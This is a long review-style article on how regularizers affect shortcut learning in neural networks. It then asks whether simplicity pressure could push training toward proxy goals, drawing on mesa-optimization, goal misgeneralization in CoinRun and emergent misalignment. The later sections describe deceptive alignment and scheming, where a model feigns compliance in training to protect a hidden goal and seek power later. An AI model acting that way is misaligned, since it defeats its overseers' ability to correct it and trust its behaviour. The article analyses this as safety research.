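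Suppose a batch of 100 examples contains two minority examples, and the network follows the spurious feature. If its margins are 1 on majority examples and −1 on minority examples, the minority examples account for 8% of the total loss. If all the outputs become five times as large, the minority examples account for 94% of the loss, and their share of the combined slope of the loss rises from 5% to 75%. The next step therefore depends mostly on the minority examples, which contradict the shortcut, much as if the designer had weighted them more heavily.

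A large step in that direction can disrupt the parts of the network that detect the spurious feature. With a low learning rate, the network can keep those parts and gradually memorize the minority examples. Consistent with this, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples during training. In a ResNet-18 trained with a high learning rate, nearly all the units that responded mainly to the core feature after the first few steps continued to do so, while many that responded mainly to the spurious feature changed.

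This evidence is mostly correlational, and Barsbey and colleagues say that their explanation is far from complete. But they found evidence against an alternative suggested by Puli and colleagues, that high learning rates help by making the margins more equal. If that were so, the average losses on majority and minority examples should become more similar as the learning rate rises. On Double MNIST, the majority loss instead fell from about 0.95% of the minority loss at a low learning rate to 0.0007% at a high one. The difference on Colored MNIST was small but in the same direction.

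The learning rate seems to matter mainly at the start of training. On ordinary CIFAR-10, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 after about 1,000 steps preserved almost all of the higher rate's benefit.

### Compressible networks without the shortcut

Barsbey and colleagues measured compressibility by pruning trained networks. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the neurons or filters and calculated the average fraction of test accuracy that remained. For the ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, this fraction ranged from 0.25 to 0.77 across learning rates. High learning rates made the networks easier to prune and less reliant on colour.

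This result counts against the idea that a more compressed network is more likely to use a shortcut. The rule "red means three" is short, but a network that relies on it has to memorize every three that isn't red, which may occupy many neurons. A network that recognizes digits has fewer exceptions to store. Prunability is a different measure from description length, so the result does not contradict the finding that a description-length penalty can favour a shortcut when data are scarce.

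Compressibility does not guarantee robustness either. On MNIST-CIFAR, networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization kept up to 77% of their accuracy after pruning, compared with at most 69% for networks from the learning-rate sweep. But the accuracy of the sharpness-aware networks before pruning never exceeded 34.1%. Barsbey and colleagues also obtained one property without the other by averaging the weights of several trained networks.

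These experiments tested how well networks perform after pruning, not whether pruning changes which feature they use. Barsbey and colleagues describe earlier findings on robustness and compression as mixed. Those findings cover both pruning and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

### Penalizing the outputs

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling as a remedy for gradient starvation. It adds $\frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$ to the logistic loss, which penalizes large outputs instead of large weights.

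In the bird example from the start of this article, the L2 penalty is a hundred times larger for the shape rule than for the background rule. Both rules output ±1, so a penalty on the outputs is the same for both, and the background rule loses the advantage it had from its larger input values.

The penalty also keeps the gradient from fading once the network has learned an easy feature. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss on an example is lowest at a margin of about 1.6. Suppose a network relies on the background and has memorized the minority examples, with margins of 5 on the majority and 1 on the minority. Under the logistic loss alone, increasing any example's margin still lowers the loss, but the slope on a majority example is only 0.007. With the penalty, the loss falls when a majority example's margin shrinks, with a slope of 0.49, or when a minority example's margin grows, with a slope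 of 0.17. Moving weight from the background to the bird's shape can shrink the majority margins and grow the minority ones.

Pezeshki and colleagues explain the same effect by noting that a network can lower its loss on an example either by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on an existing feature also raises the network's outputs on all other examples with that feature, which a penalty on the outputs discourages. In their very wide network, replacing the weight penalty with this output penalty removed the coupling between features that had caused gradient starvation.

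In the crescent experiment, spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary that ordinary training had lost. Another experiment used a version of Colored MNIST with two labels, where colour predicted the label better than the digit did in training but usually pointed to the wrong label in testing. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour. When shown only the colours, without the digits, it made as many errors as the ordinary network but with much less confidence, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present.

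On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This experiment used a variant of the penalty that pulls the outputs toward a chosen value instead of zero. Each of the two labels had its own penalty strength and target value, so there were four numbers to tune.

Tuning is the main weakness of these results. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test environment to choose settings for Colored MNIST and worst-group accuracy to choose them for CelebA. They caution that the Colored MNIST result shows only that the method can give some control over which features a network learns.

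### Later tests of spectral decoupling

Shrestha and colleagues compared spectral decoupling with ordinary training using the same network and search procedure for both. They averaged accuracy over the groups in each dataset:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 80.3 | 88.6 |
| Biased MNIST | 42.0 | 41.3 |
| GQA | 44.8 | 46.9 |

The benefit on CelebA persisted, though in a single run. Biased MNIST has seven spurious features, such as background colour, texture and digit position, each of which matches the label in 70% of the training images. Penalizing outputs did not help there, perhaps because a network that stops depending on one easy feature can start depending on another. On GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, the gain of two points also came from a single run and could be due to chance.

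Results on medical images were similarly mixed. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) added small square patches to 25% of benign and 2.5% of cancerous prostate images in the training set, and only to cancerous images in the test set. Accuracy was 75.2% with weight decay and 83.7% when spectral decoupling replaced it. A network trained with patches on every image reached 87.5%, since the patches gave it no shortcut to learn.

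They obtained this gain only with the flexible version, after tuning it extensively on the test data. Small changes to the settings lowered accuracy considerably, and the simple version did not help at all. In another experiment, on COVID-19 X-rays, most of the added healthy images came from one hospital, so a network could use signs of the hospital as a shortcut. Adding these images hurt performance on outside data about equally with either penalty, and Pohjonen and colleagues concluded that spectral decoupling had not prevented the shortcut.

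Spectral decoupling may still help with other changes in the data. On prostate images from another hospital, its simple version was 9.5 points more accurate than weight decay. The two hospitals' images differed in staining and sharpness, so the gain does not show that the network avoided a particular shortcut.

### Dropout

Dropout keeps a network from depending too much on any one unit. But switching off a few units at random does not remove an easy feature that many units detect, which may be why dropout failed in the crescent experiment. Pohjonen and colleagues also trained their networks with 20% dropout, and those with weight decay still relied on the patches. Neither result rules out a benefit elsewhere, because the first comes from a toy problem and Pohjonen and colleagues did not train the same networks without dropout.

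### Penalizing selected features

If a designer knows that some features are reliable, a penalty can apply only to the others. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied a linear model with three kinds of input: known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcuts. Both kinds of concept affect the label, but the designer has identified only the known ones and cannot tell the unknown ones from shortcuts. Penalizing everything except the known concepts therefore restrains the unknown concepts as well as the shortcuts.

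An L1 penalty can increase reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the label is the sum of two unknown concepts, and a shortcut happens to equal that sum in the training data. Using the two concepts takes two weights of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. Using the shortcut takes one weight of 1, for a penalty of 1, so L1 puts all the weight on the shortcut. A weak L2 penalty spreads the weight, giving 1/3 to each concept and 2/3 to the shortcut.

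Hong and colleagues tested these penalties on simulated data with two known concepts, two unknown ones and a shortcut. They also tried a mixture of L1 and L2 called EYE, and a penalty that charges each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect on the label. The results depended on what the shortcut was correlated with:

- If it was correlated only with the known concepts, every penalty removed it. The model could get the same information from the unpenalized concepts.
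- If it was also correlated with the unknown concepts, or was a noisy copy of the label, only the causal-effect penalty removed it. L1, L2 and EYE increased the model's reliance on the shortcut in the case with unknown concepts.

The researchers gave the causal-effect penalty an effect of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature. Designers usually lack this information, so the penalty's success is less impressive than it looks. When the researchers replaced the linear model with a small neural network, the penalties were less effective even when the shortcut was correlated only with the known concepts.

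An L2 penalty can increase the size of a shortcut's weight, although they also state that it never does. In the two-feature regression described earlier, the penalty raised the spurious weight from zero. Their proof shows that the penalty shrinks the weights on certain combinations of features, but the weight on one feature in a combination can still increase. Their own simulations also show this.

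On real data, stronger penalties often removed useful features along with the shortcut. In MultiNLI, penalties above 0.01 reduced reliance on negation words but also worsened predictions on test data. On Colored MNIST, a wide range of strengths worked well. In a task of predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care, Hong and colleagues added ten shortcuts derived from the length of stay itself, and these were hard to remove with the penalties. A designer who doesn't know how the shortcut relates to the core features can't predict which of these outcomes will occur.

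### Restricting layers, regions and simple predictions

Pressure toward simplicity can also work against a shortcut if it limits a resource the shortcut needs. *OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) introduces image networks that use as few layers as possible for each image and base their predictions on fewer parts of it. The paper treats a rule that uses a digit's shape, colour and background as more complex than one that uses only its shape, so by this measure a preference for simplicity favours the core feature.

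Their networks did better than conventional ones on several datasets with spurious features, and combining the design with other remedies improved the results further. However, later layers also give more weight to images that are difficult for earlier layers. These are often minority examples, so the gain may come partly from reweighting. Restricting a network to fewer regions seems less likely to help when the spurious feature is small, such as a metal token in an X-ray.

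Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2023), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, discourage the simple solution directly. They first train a simple model, then train the final model with a penalty on the information its predictions share with the simple model's, beyond what the label explains. This encourages the final model to use other features. The penalty would also discourage the use of a core feature if that were the simplest one available.

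Gong and Fu found in *Unraveling the Complexities of Simplicity Bias* that balancing the different kinds of examples in the data, distorting the simple feature or searching for a good initialization reduced simplicity bias more than adding training data or more informative features, which are standard ways of improving generalization. Balancing makes the shortcut less predictive, and distortion makes it harder to use. The benefit of a good initialization fits the earlier finding that pretraining can make core features easier to learn.

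### The regularizers compared

| Regularizer | What it restrains | Observed effect on shortcut use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | Which solutions training can settle into | Large reduction on artificial datasets, small gain on CelebA | Good for artificial data, limited for natural images |
| L1 penalty on all weights | Number and size of nonzero weights | Reduction at the best settings | Limited: three artificial datasets |
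| Sharpness-aware minimization | Sensitivity of the loss to changes in the weights | Reduction on digits, little on collages | Limited: three artificial datasets |
| Spectral decoupling | Size of the outputs | Reduction on CelebA, none with several spurious features or with hospital signs | Moderate, but results depend on tuning |
| Dropout | Dependence on individual units | No visible reduction | Weak: one toy comparison |
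| L1, L2 or EYE on features not known to be reliable | Weights on both unknown core features and shortcuts | Reduction or increase, depending on correlations; can suppress core features | Moderate: simulations and three real datasets |
| Causal-effect penalty | Weights on features with little estimated effect | Reduction when the estimates are accurate | Limited: simulations supplied the right estimates |
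| Fewer layers and image regions | Depth and area used for each prediction | Reduction | Limited: training also emphasized difficult images |
| Pruning | Number of neurons or filters | Unclear; networks that relied less on shortcuts often survived pruning better | Indirect |

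## Whether simplicity pressure could select a simpler goal

Pressure toward simplicity could lead training to a simpler goal than the one the designers intended, but no experiment seems to have tested whether a stronger weight penalty does this. The argument is strongest when both goals fit the training data equally well. However, a capable model that already understands both goals may gain very little simplicity by adopting the simpler one. Agents in video games do learn unintended goals, though how easy a goal is to detect only partly explains which one they learn. The most relevant evidence is that a language model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice can fit the data with smaller weight changes by becoming harmful in general than by becoming harmful only about medicine.

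### Systems that pursue goals

An unintended goal can do more damage than an unintended feature. A classifier that relies on an image's background only gives a wrong label, but an agent with the wrong goal can use all its skill to pursue it over many steps.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that lower the loss. If gradient descent produces a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, the network is a mesa-optimizer. Its goal may differ from the reward or loss used in training.

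In one of their examples, designers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent then earns the same reward whether its goal is "reach a door" or "reach something red". The second goal is a proxy objective, which matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with this proxy would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

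Simplicity pressure may also affect whether training produces a mesa-optimizer. A general program for finding paths takes fewer bits to describe than a list of every turn in a long maze, so a penalty on description length could favour the program even if training included only that one maze. A penalty on computing time would tend to favour the list, because following stored turns is faster than searching. Hubinger and colleagues count parameter regularization among the sources of simplicity bias. They also wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer without a precise definition of the term.

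### The argument for a simpler proxy

Set out in full, the argument that simplicity pressure favours a proxy needs five premises:

1. Training produces a system that pursues a goal, and the goal has a description length of its own.
2. More than one goal leads to the behaviour that training rewards.
3. Many of these goals are proxies and few are faithful to the intended one, so some proxy probably has a shorter description.
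4. Training favours systems with shorter descriptions, and a shorter goal makes the whole system's description shorter.
5. Whatever reward the agent loses in training by pursuing the proxy matters less than the saving in description.

Hubinger and colleagues use an example to support the claim that many goals fit the same behavior. Pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, which always lights ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses behaves the same as one that maximizes light. The delay gives a careful observer enough information to tell which event earns the reward, but training selects agents by their behavior.

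They then argue that because there are more proxies than faithful goals, there are more chances for a proxy to be short, and they expect that in most cases several proxies will be simpler than any faithful goal. If the intended goal and nine proxies had lengths drawn at random from the same range, the intended goal would be the shortest only one time in ten, or one time in a hundred with 99 proxies. But the designers chose the intended goal, so its length may not resemble a random draw, and it could be unusually simple or unusually complicated.

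Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as their main illustration, though they offer it as an analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Natural selection favours organisms that spread their genes, yet people mostly care about things like food and avoiding pain. Early humans could not observe DNA, so a brain that aimed directly at spreading genes would have needed an inborn model of DNA, which would have taken a long description. Food and pain are closely tied to the senses, so goals that refer to them can be described more briefly.

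In the two-part code described earlier, the strength of the penalty can determine which goal has the lower total. Suppose the intended goal takes 50 more bits to describe than a proxy. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, the proxy has the lower total at any positive penalty, and more data of the same kind doesn't change that. Now suppose the goals lead to different behaviour in 100 of a million training episodes, and the proxy adds 2 bits of loss in each of those 100. The proxy saves 50 bits of description but adds 200 bits of loss, so the intended goal has the lower total. If the penalty on each bit of description were five times as large, the saving would count as 250 bits and the proxy would have the lower total. A stronger penalty therefore acts like a smaller training set, as it does with features.

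### Pointing to a goal the model already knows

A capable model may already represent the intended goal, in which case adopting it could take very few extra bits. For example, a language model needs some concept of honesty to predict conversations well, whether or not honesty guides its own behaviour. A goal of being honest would then only need to refer to that concept.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system can learn about the training objective from its inputs and have a goal that points to what it has learned, which takes less description than a complete built-in copy of the objective. A system with an unrelated goal can also do without the copy. It can work out what training rewards and behave accordingly, to keep training from changing its real goal. They call this deceptive alignment. A description-length penalty would thus favour both kinds of system over one with a full copy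 of the intended goal, but it would not determine which of the two training produces.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) tries to estimate how much a simpler goal could save for schemers, which are models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate such a plan, so training has many chances to find a simple one. This means the figures apply to ordinary proxies only by analogy.

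He first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. Leaving out the concept of honesty would therefore save a schemer at most about a millionth of the model's parameters. A schemer needs the concept anyway, because it has to understand what its trainers want in order to appear to comply.

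The remaining difference between goals is how many parameters the model needs to point to the relevant concept. Carlsmith supposes that the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a thousand trillion, so 50 bits are enough to give each one a unique label. If each bit takes one parameter and the intended goal's label is about average length, a goal with the shortest possible label would need at most 50 fewer parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. He expects the details to be tricky and does not work them out.

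A saving this small could still decide between two goals that were otherwise exactly tied, but real training does not find the exact minimum of any total, and other influences could easily outweigh a difference of 50 parameters. Carlsmith thinks one such influence is the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, such as checking whether it is safe to stop pretending. He guesses that this disadvantage is larger than the advantage of having a simple goal. An ordinary proxy such as "go to the red thing" involves no pretence, so his guess gives no reason to think that training would avoid it.

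The estimate also counts parameters, while a weight penalty adds up their squares. A single weight of 1 adds 200 times as much to that sum as fifty weights of 0.01 combined. A goal that takes few parameters to point to may therefore incur a large penalty if those parameters have to be large.

### Does Occam's razor apply to goals?

Preferring simple explanations makes sense when the patterns in the world are simple. Carlsmith points out that this reason does not easily apply to goals. A theory of how a ball moves can be right or wrong, and a simpler theory may be more likely to be right. A goal has no such fact to match unless there are objective moral truths.

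Training may still favor simple goals, although the objection weakens one reason to expect this. Carlsmith compares the case to a person who doesn't believe in moral truths but still prefers a simple morality, because simple theories tend to be correct about other things. Adding a weight penalty gives a separate and clearer reason to expect the bias, since the penalty applies to every weight, whether the weight helps represent a fact or a goal.

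Carlsmith also warns against confusing a simple goal with a common kind of goal. If most of the goals that fit the training data would motivate scheming, training may be more likely to arrive at one of them, but their number doesn't make any one of them simple. A stronger penalty on description length would not particularly favor these goals unless they individually had short descriptions.

Taken at face value, the argument also predicts strange goals. If training always found the shortest goal that fits, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the shortest for a model with detailed knowledge of physics, then a schemer trained to collect gold coins could end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. One could reply that concepts that matter in training become easier to use as goals, but this would also apply to the intended goal, which matters in training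 too.

The intended goal might already be simple, like "get gold coins in this episode", although "act in accordance with human values" is presumably complicated. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and others have since described minimizing the error in predicting the next word of a text as a simple goal, comparable to the simplest long-term goals. How much simpler a proxy can be than the intended goal therefore depends heavily on which goal the designers intend.

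A trained network may not store its goal in one place. Carlsmith distinguishes clean goal-directedness, in which a separate goal component guides a general search procedure, from a messier kind in which goals are mixed in with habits and capabilities. In a messy system, changing the goal also changes the habits, so the system with the simpler goal may not be the simpler system overall.

### CoinRun

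Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that kept their skills in a new environment but pursued the wrong goal. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to earn more reward. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

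In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles competently. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training with 100,000 levels. Its standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, versus 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small advantage could come from getting stuck or killed less often.

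The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to "go to the end". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The agent's critic, the part that estimated how much reward was still to come, gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall, and seeing the coin made no measurable difference. One part of the system had therefore learned to go right while another had learned to value the wall, so it is doubtful that the system had a single goal whose length could be measured.

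Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal because it uses simpler features or because it gives the agent more frequent feedback. Their experiment with keys and chests seems to fit the second explanation. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

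These experiments show that agents can learn proxies, but not that they learned them because the proxies were simpler. "Go right" looks simpler than "find the coin", but nobody measured the complexity of either goal or changed it while keeping everything else the same. Langosco and colleagues also say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The agents behaved as if they had a goal, but a collection of learned reflexes could produce the same behavior.

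### How much contrary evidence it takes

Training on examples that distinguish two goals can outweigh a preference for the simpler one. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level, even though the coins in training were spread over only the last 20% of it.

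The amount of contradicting data needed to overcome a proxy varies from task to task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels in which a proxy and the true goal led to different behaviour. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, and the proxy was to go to the corner. With ordinary training, the proxy persisted until about 10% of levels contradicted it, and the same was true in a game with keys and chests. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

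They also proved that rare exceptions may fail to remove a proxy. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the true goal and the proxy differ on a share $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at the proxy. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the agent can ignore the true goal and still come within 0.01 of the best average. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and it holds regardless of which goal is simpler.

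Abdel Sadek and colleagues then changed the training objective, training the agent on levels where its estimated regret was high. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that runs to the empty corner does badly whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those levels in training. In the corner game, agents trained with every version of this method learned to find the cheese when 1% of levels contradicted the proxy. The most capable version was given the best possible return for each level, and it worked in all three games at every nonzero share of contradicting levels they tested, down to 0.001%. With estimated returns, however, the method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

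This resembles the results on Waterbirds, where a strong weight penalty hurt performance on the worst group under the average loss but accompanied an improvement under group DRO. In both settings, the training objective determines how much a few contrary examples count. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not vary a penalty, so it is unknown whether regret-based training would also change a penalty's effect.

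Contradicting every proxy could be much harder when the intended goal is complicated. Hubinger and colleagues consider what would happen if training found goals in order of their length in bits, shortest first. There are up to $2^L - 1$ descriptions shorter than $L$ bits, which is 1,023 for a goal of 10 bits and about a thousand trillion for a goal of 50. They conclude that separating the intended goal from all the shorter alternatives becomes exponentially harder as the goal gets longer. However, a single training situation can rule out many alternatives at once. If each situation eliminated half of those remaining, about 50 would be enough for the longer goal. The difficulty is finding situations that divide the alternatives so evenly, especially when the designers don't know what the alternatives are.

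### Colour, shape and ease of detection

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way. The agent seemed to have learned to seek yellow objects rather than lines. This matches the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers, where colour also took the fewest parameters to learn.

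In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that the original game shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made the lines disappear about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours, used a small maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sequence of training levels. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

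The result changed when the line was green, with many agents preferring it to a yellow gem. An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some agents had learned to find the yellow line mainly through the green channel and others mainly through the red one. An agent that relied on the green channel would go to a green line, which could look like a preference for shape.

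To test this, they trained 100 more agents on a black background. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. The channel seems to explain much of the apparent preference for colour, but not all of it.

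A general preference for the easier feature can't explain why one agent used the red channel and another the green, because their training differed only in the seed. Of 512 agents trained with different seeds to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining good at the task.

Agents do not always favour colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. They trained 12 agents on a single object and the other 96 on one object followed by another. When they then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, shape guided the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross shape had the strongest influence of any feature, and black had the weakest.

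Their agents' choices also depended on what they had learned first. Features of the first object kept influencing choices after training on the second, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared one feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new object's other feature. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of training could change an agent's preferences considerably. If training simply selected the shortest goal that fitted the final task, the order should have mattered much less.

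Ease of detection is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, but it does not predict the goal by itself. How easy a feature is to detect depends on how the game draws its objects and what the network has already learned, and chance decides between features that are about equally easy. None of these studies predicted the agents' goals from separate measurements of how hard each feature was to learn, the way Marty and colleagues did for features in classifiers.

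### A general tendency that costs less than a narrow one

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one area can make it harmful in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday question. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why training produces the broad tendency when a narrow one would be enough to fit the data.

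A chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Mixing in good advice on other subjects until bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data still left the model broadly misaligned. With enough good advice to eliminate the broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

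Turner and colleagues succeeded with a more direct method. They penalized the model during training for answering questions outside medicine differently from the original model. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one model's predicted probabilities are from another's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The narrow solution was therefore possible, although ordinary training had not produced it.

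They next compared the broad and narrow solutions in three forms. These were a steering vector, which is a single list of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and two adapters of different sizes, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. They scaled each solution's learned numbers up and down and measured the loss on the medical data at each magnitude. The broad solution reached a lower loss, typically at a smaller magnitude. Its loss also rose more slowly when they added random noise.

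This is close to a direct test of norm pressure because it compares the two quantities that a weight penalty adds together. Write $\ell$ for the loss and $n$ for the size of the learned weights. The difference between the penalized totals is

$$(\ell_{\text{narrow}} - \ell_{\text{broad}}) + \lambda\,(n_{\text{narrow}}^2 - n_{\text{broad}}^2).$$

If the broad solution has both the lower loss and the smaller weights, both brackets are positive, so its total is lower at every $\lambda$, including zero, and its advantage grows as $\lambda$ rises. This differs from the choice between bird and background, where the bird had the lower loss and a penalty had to outweigh that difference.

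A strong penalty might still prevent broad misalignment by keeping the model from changing at all. Suppose the broad solution has a loss of 1 and a squared size of 1, the narrow solution has a loss of 1.1 and a squared size of 2, and the unchanged model has a loss of 2 and a size of 0. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 1.1, 1.3 and 2, so the broad solution has the lowest total. At $\lambda = 2$ they are 3, 5.1 and 2, so the lowest is the unchanged model, which still gives good advice, as its designers wanted. The narrow solution does not have the lowest total at any penalty strength in this example. The strong penalty helps only because it applies to changes from a well-behaved model, and not to all the model's weights as in the BERT experiments.

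The comparison is limited because Turner and colleagues did not vary a weight penalty during training, and rescaling a finished solution may not find the best one at each size. A commenter on the post also pointed out that the narrow solution was trained with an extra KL penalty, which would tend to raise its loss on the medical data. Another result partly answers this objection. When Turner and colleagues removed the KL penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model became broadly misaligned again, so the narrow solution was not stable under ordinary training on these data.

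### Why the broad solution might fit better

Surprisingly, a broad tendency fits the medical data better than one tailored to medicine. One of the post's authors suggested in the comments that the narrow model has to detect whether each question is medical, and that occasional uncertainty about this raises its loss sharply. Suppose the broad model assigns every harmful answer in the data a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.22. Suppose the narrow model assigns 90% to most of them, but fails to recognize one question in twenty as medical and assigns that answer only 1%. Its average loss is 0.33, even though it does better on 19 questions out of 20. The authors had not yet tested this hypothesis directly.

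The broad tendency may also require little change to the weights because the model has already learned it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's activations and removed them at every step of fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the same directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced broad misalignment. This resembles Carlsmith's point about pointers. Fine-tuning would presumably have to change many weights to build a villainous character from nothing, but if the model already represents one, fine-tuning only has to activate it.

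The same reasoning could apply to good behaviour. If a model represents a helpful and honest character as readily as a malicious one, fine-tuning on a few kinds of honest answers might make it honest more broadly, and pressure toward small changes would then help the designers. The training data in these experiments were harmful, so the results do not show that small changes favour bad goals in general.

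These results also concern a tendency in how a model answers questions. None of them shows that the model searches for ways to reach a harmful end, so they apply to only part of the argument about mesa-optimizers. They do support the claim that a general disposition can be simpler than one with exceptions.

### Regularizers and the resulting disposition

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the strength of a weight penalty changes which of two goals a trained system adopts. Several studies of emergent misalignment have varied other parts of training, with mixed results.

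In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one set of harmful data. None fitted the data as well as usual while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. This agrees with the idea that the broad solution is easy to reach, although an untested schedule might still do both.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early, which acts somewhat like a penalty, completely avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of performance on the fine-tuning task. Models trained on insecure code could learn the task before they became broadly misaligned. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. Stronger constraints on training can thus preserve a model's original disposition when it learns the task before it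 becomes broadly misaligned, but not when the two happen together.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several regularizers in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. One was a KL penalty that kept the fine-tuned model's predictions close to those of the original, and another penalized changes in the model's internal activations. They also tried mixing ordinary examples into the data, and adding harmful directions or instructions during training so that training would put less pressure on the model to learn the harmful tendency itself.

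The KL penalty was quite effective against broad misalignment, but it also prevented narrow misalignment and made it harder to learn an unfamiliar arithmetic task. Turner and colleagues had obtained a narrowly misaligned model with the same type of penalty. The results probably differ because Turner and colleagues applied the penalty only outside medicine, while Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning examples themselves. A penalty on those examples works against whatever the model would learn from them, whether broad or narrow.

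The best method overall was to add selected examples to the training data. Kaczér and colleagues chose ordinary questions and answers that a misaligned model predicted much worse than an aligned one, leaving out refusals. This reduced broad misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow task. A broadly misaligned model has a high loss on these examples, so they serve much the same purpose as pictures of waterbirds on land. Kaczér and colleagues also cite later work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that after training with a KL penalty, a little training without it was enough to make the model broadly misaligned again.

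All of these regularizers restrain changes in behaviour or activations, or alter the data, so none of them isolates the effect of weight size. Researchers could test that effect in CoinRun by varying both the weight penalty and the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, then counting how often each agent goes for the coin. If a stronger penalty favours the simpler goal, agents trained with it should need more of these levels before they learn to seek the coin. The researchers would also have to check that heavily penalized agents could still finish a level, since an agent that plays badly will miss the coin whatever its goal.
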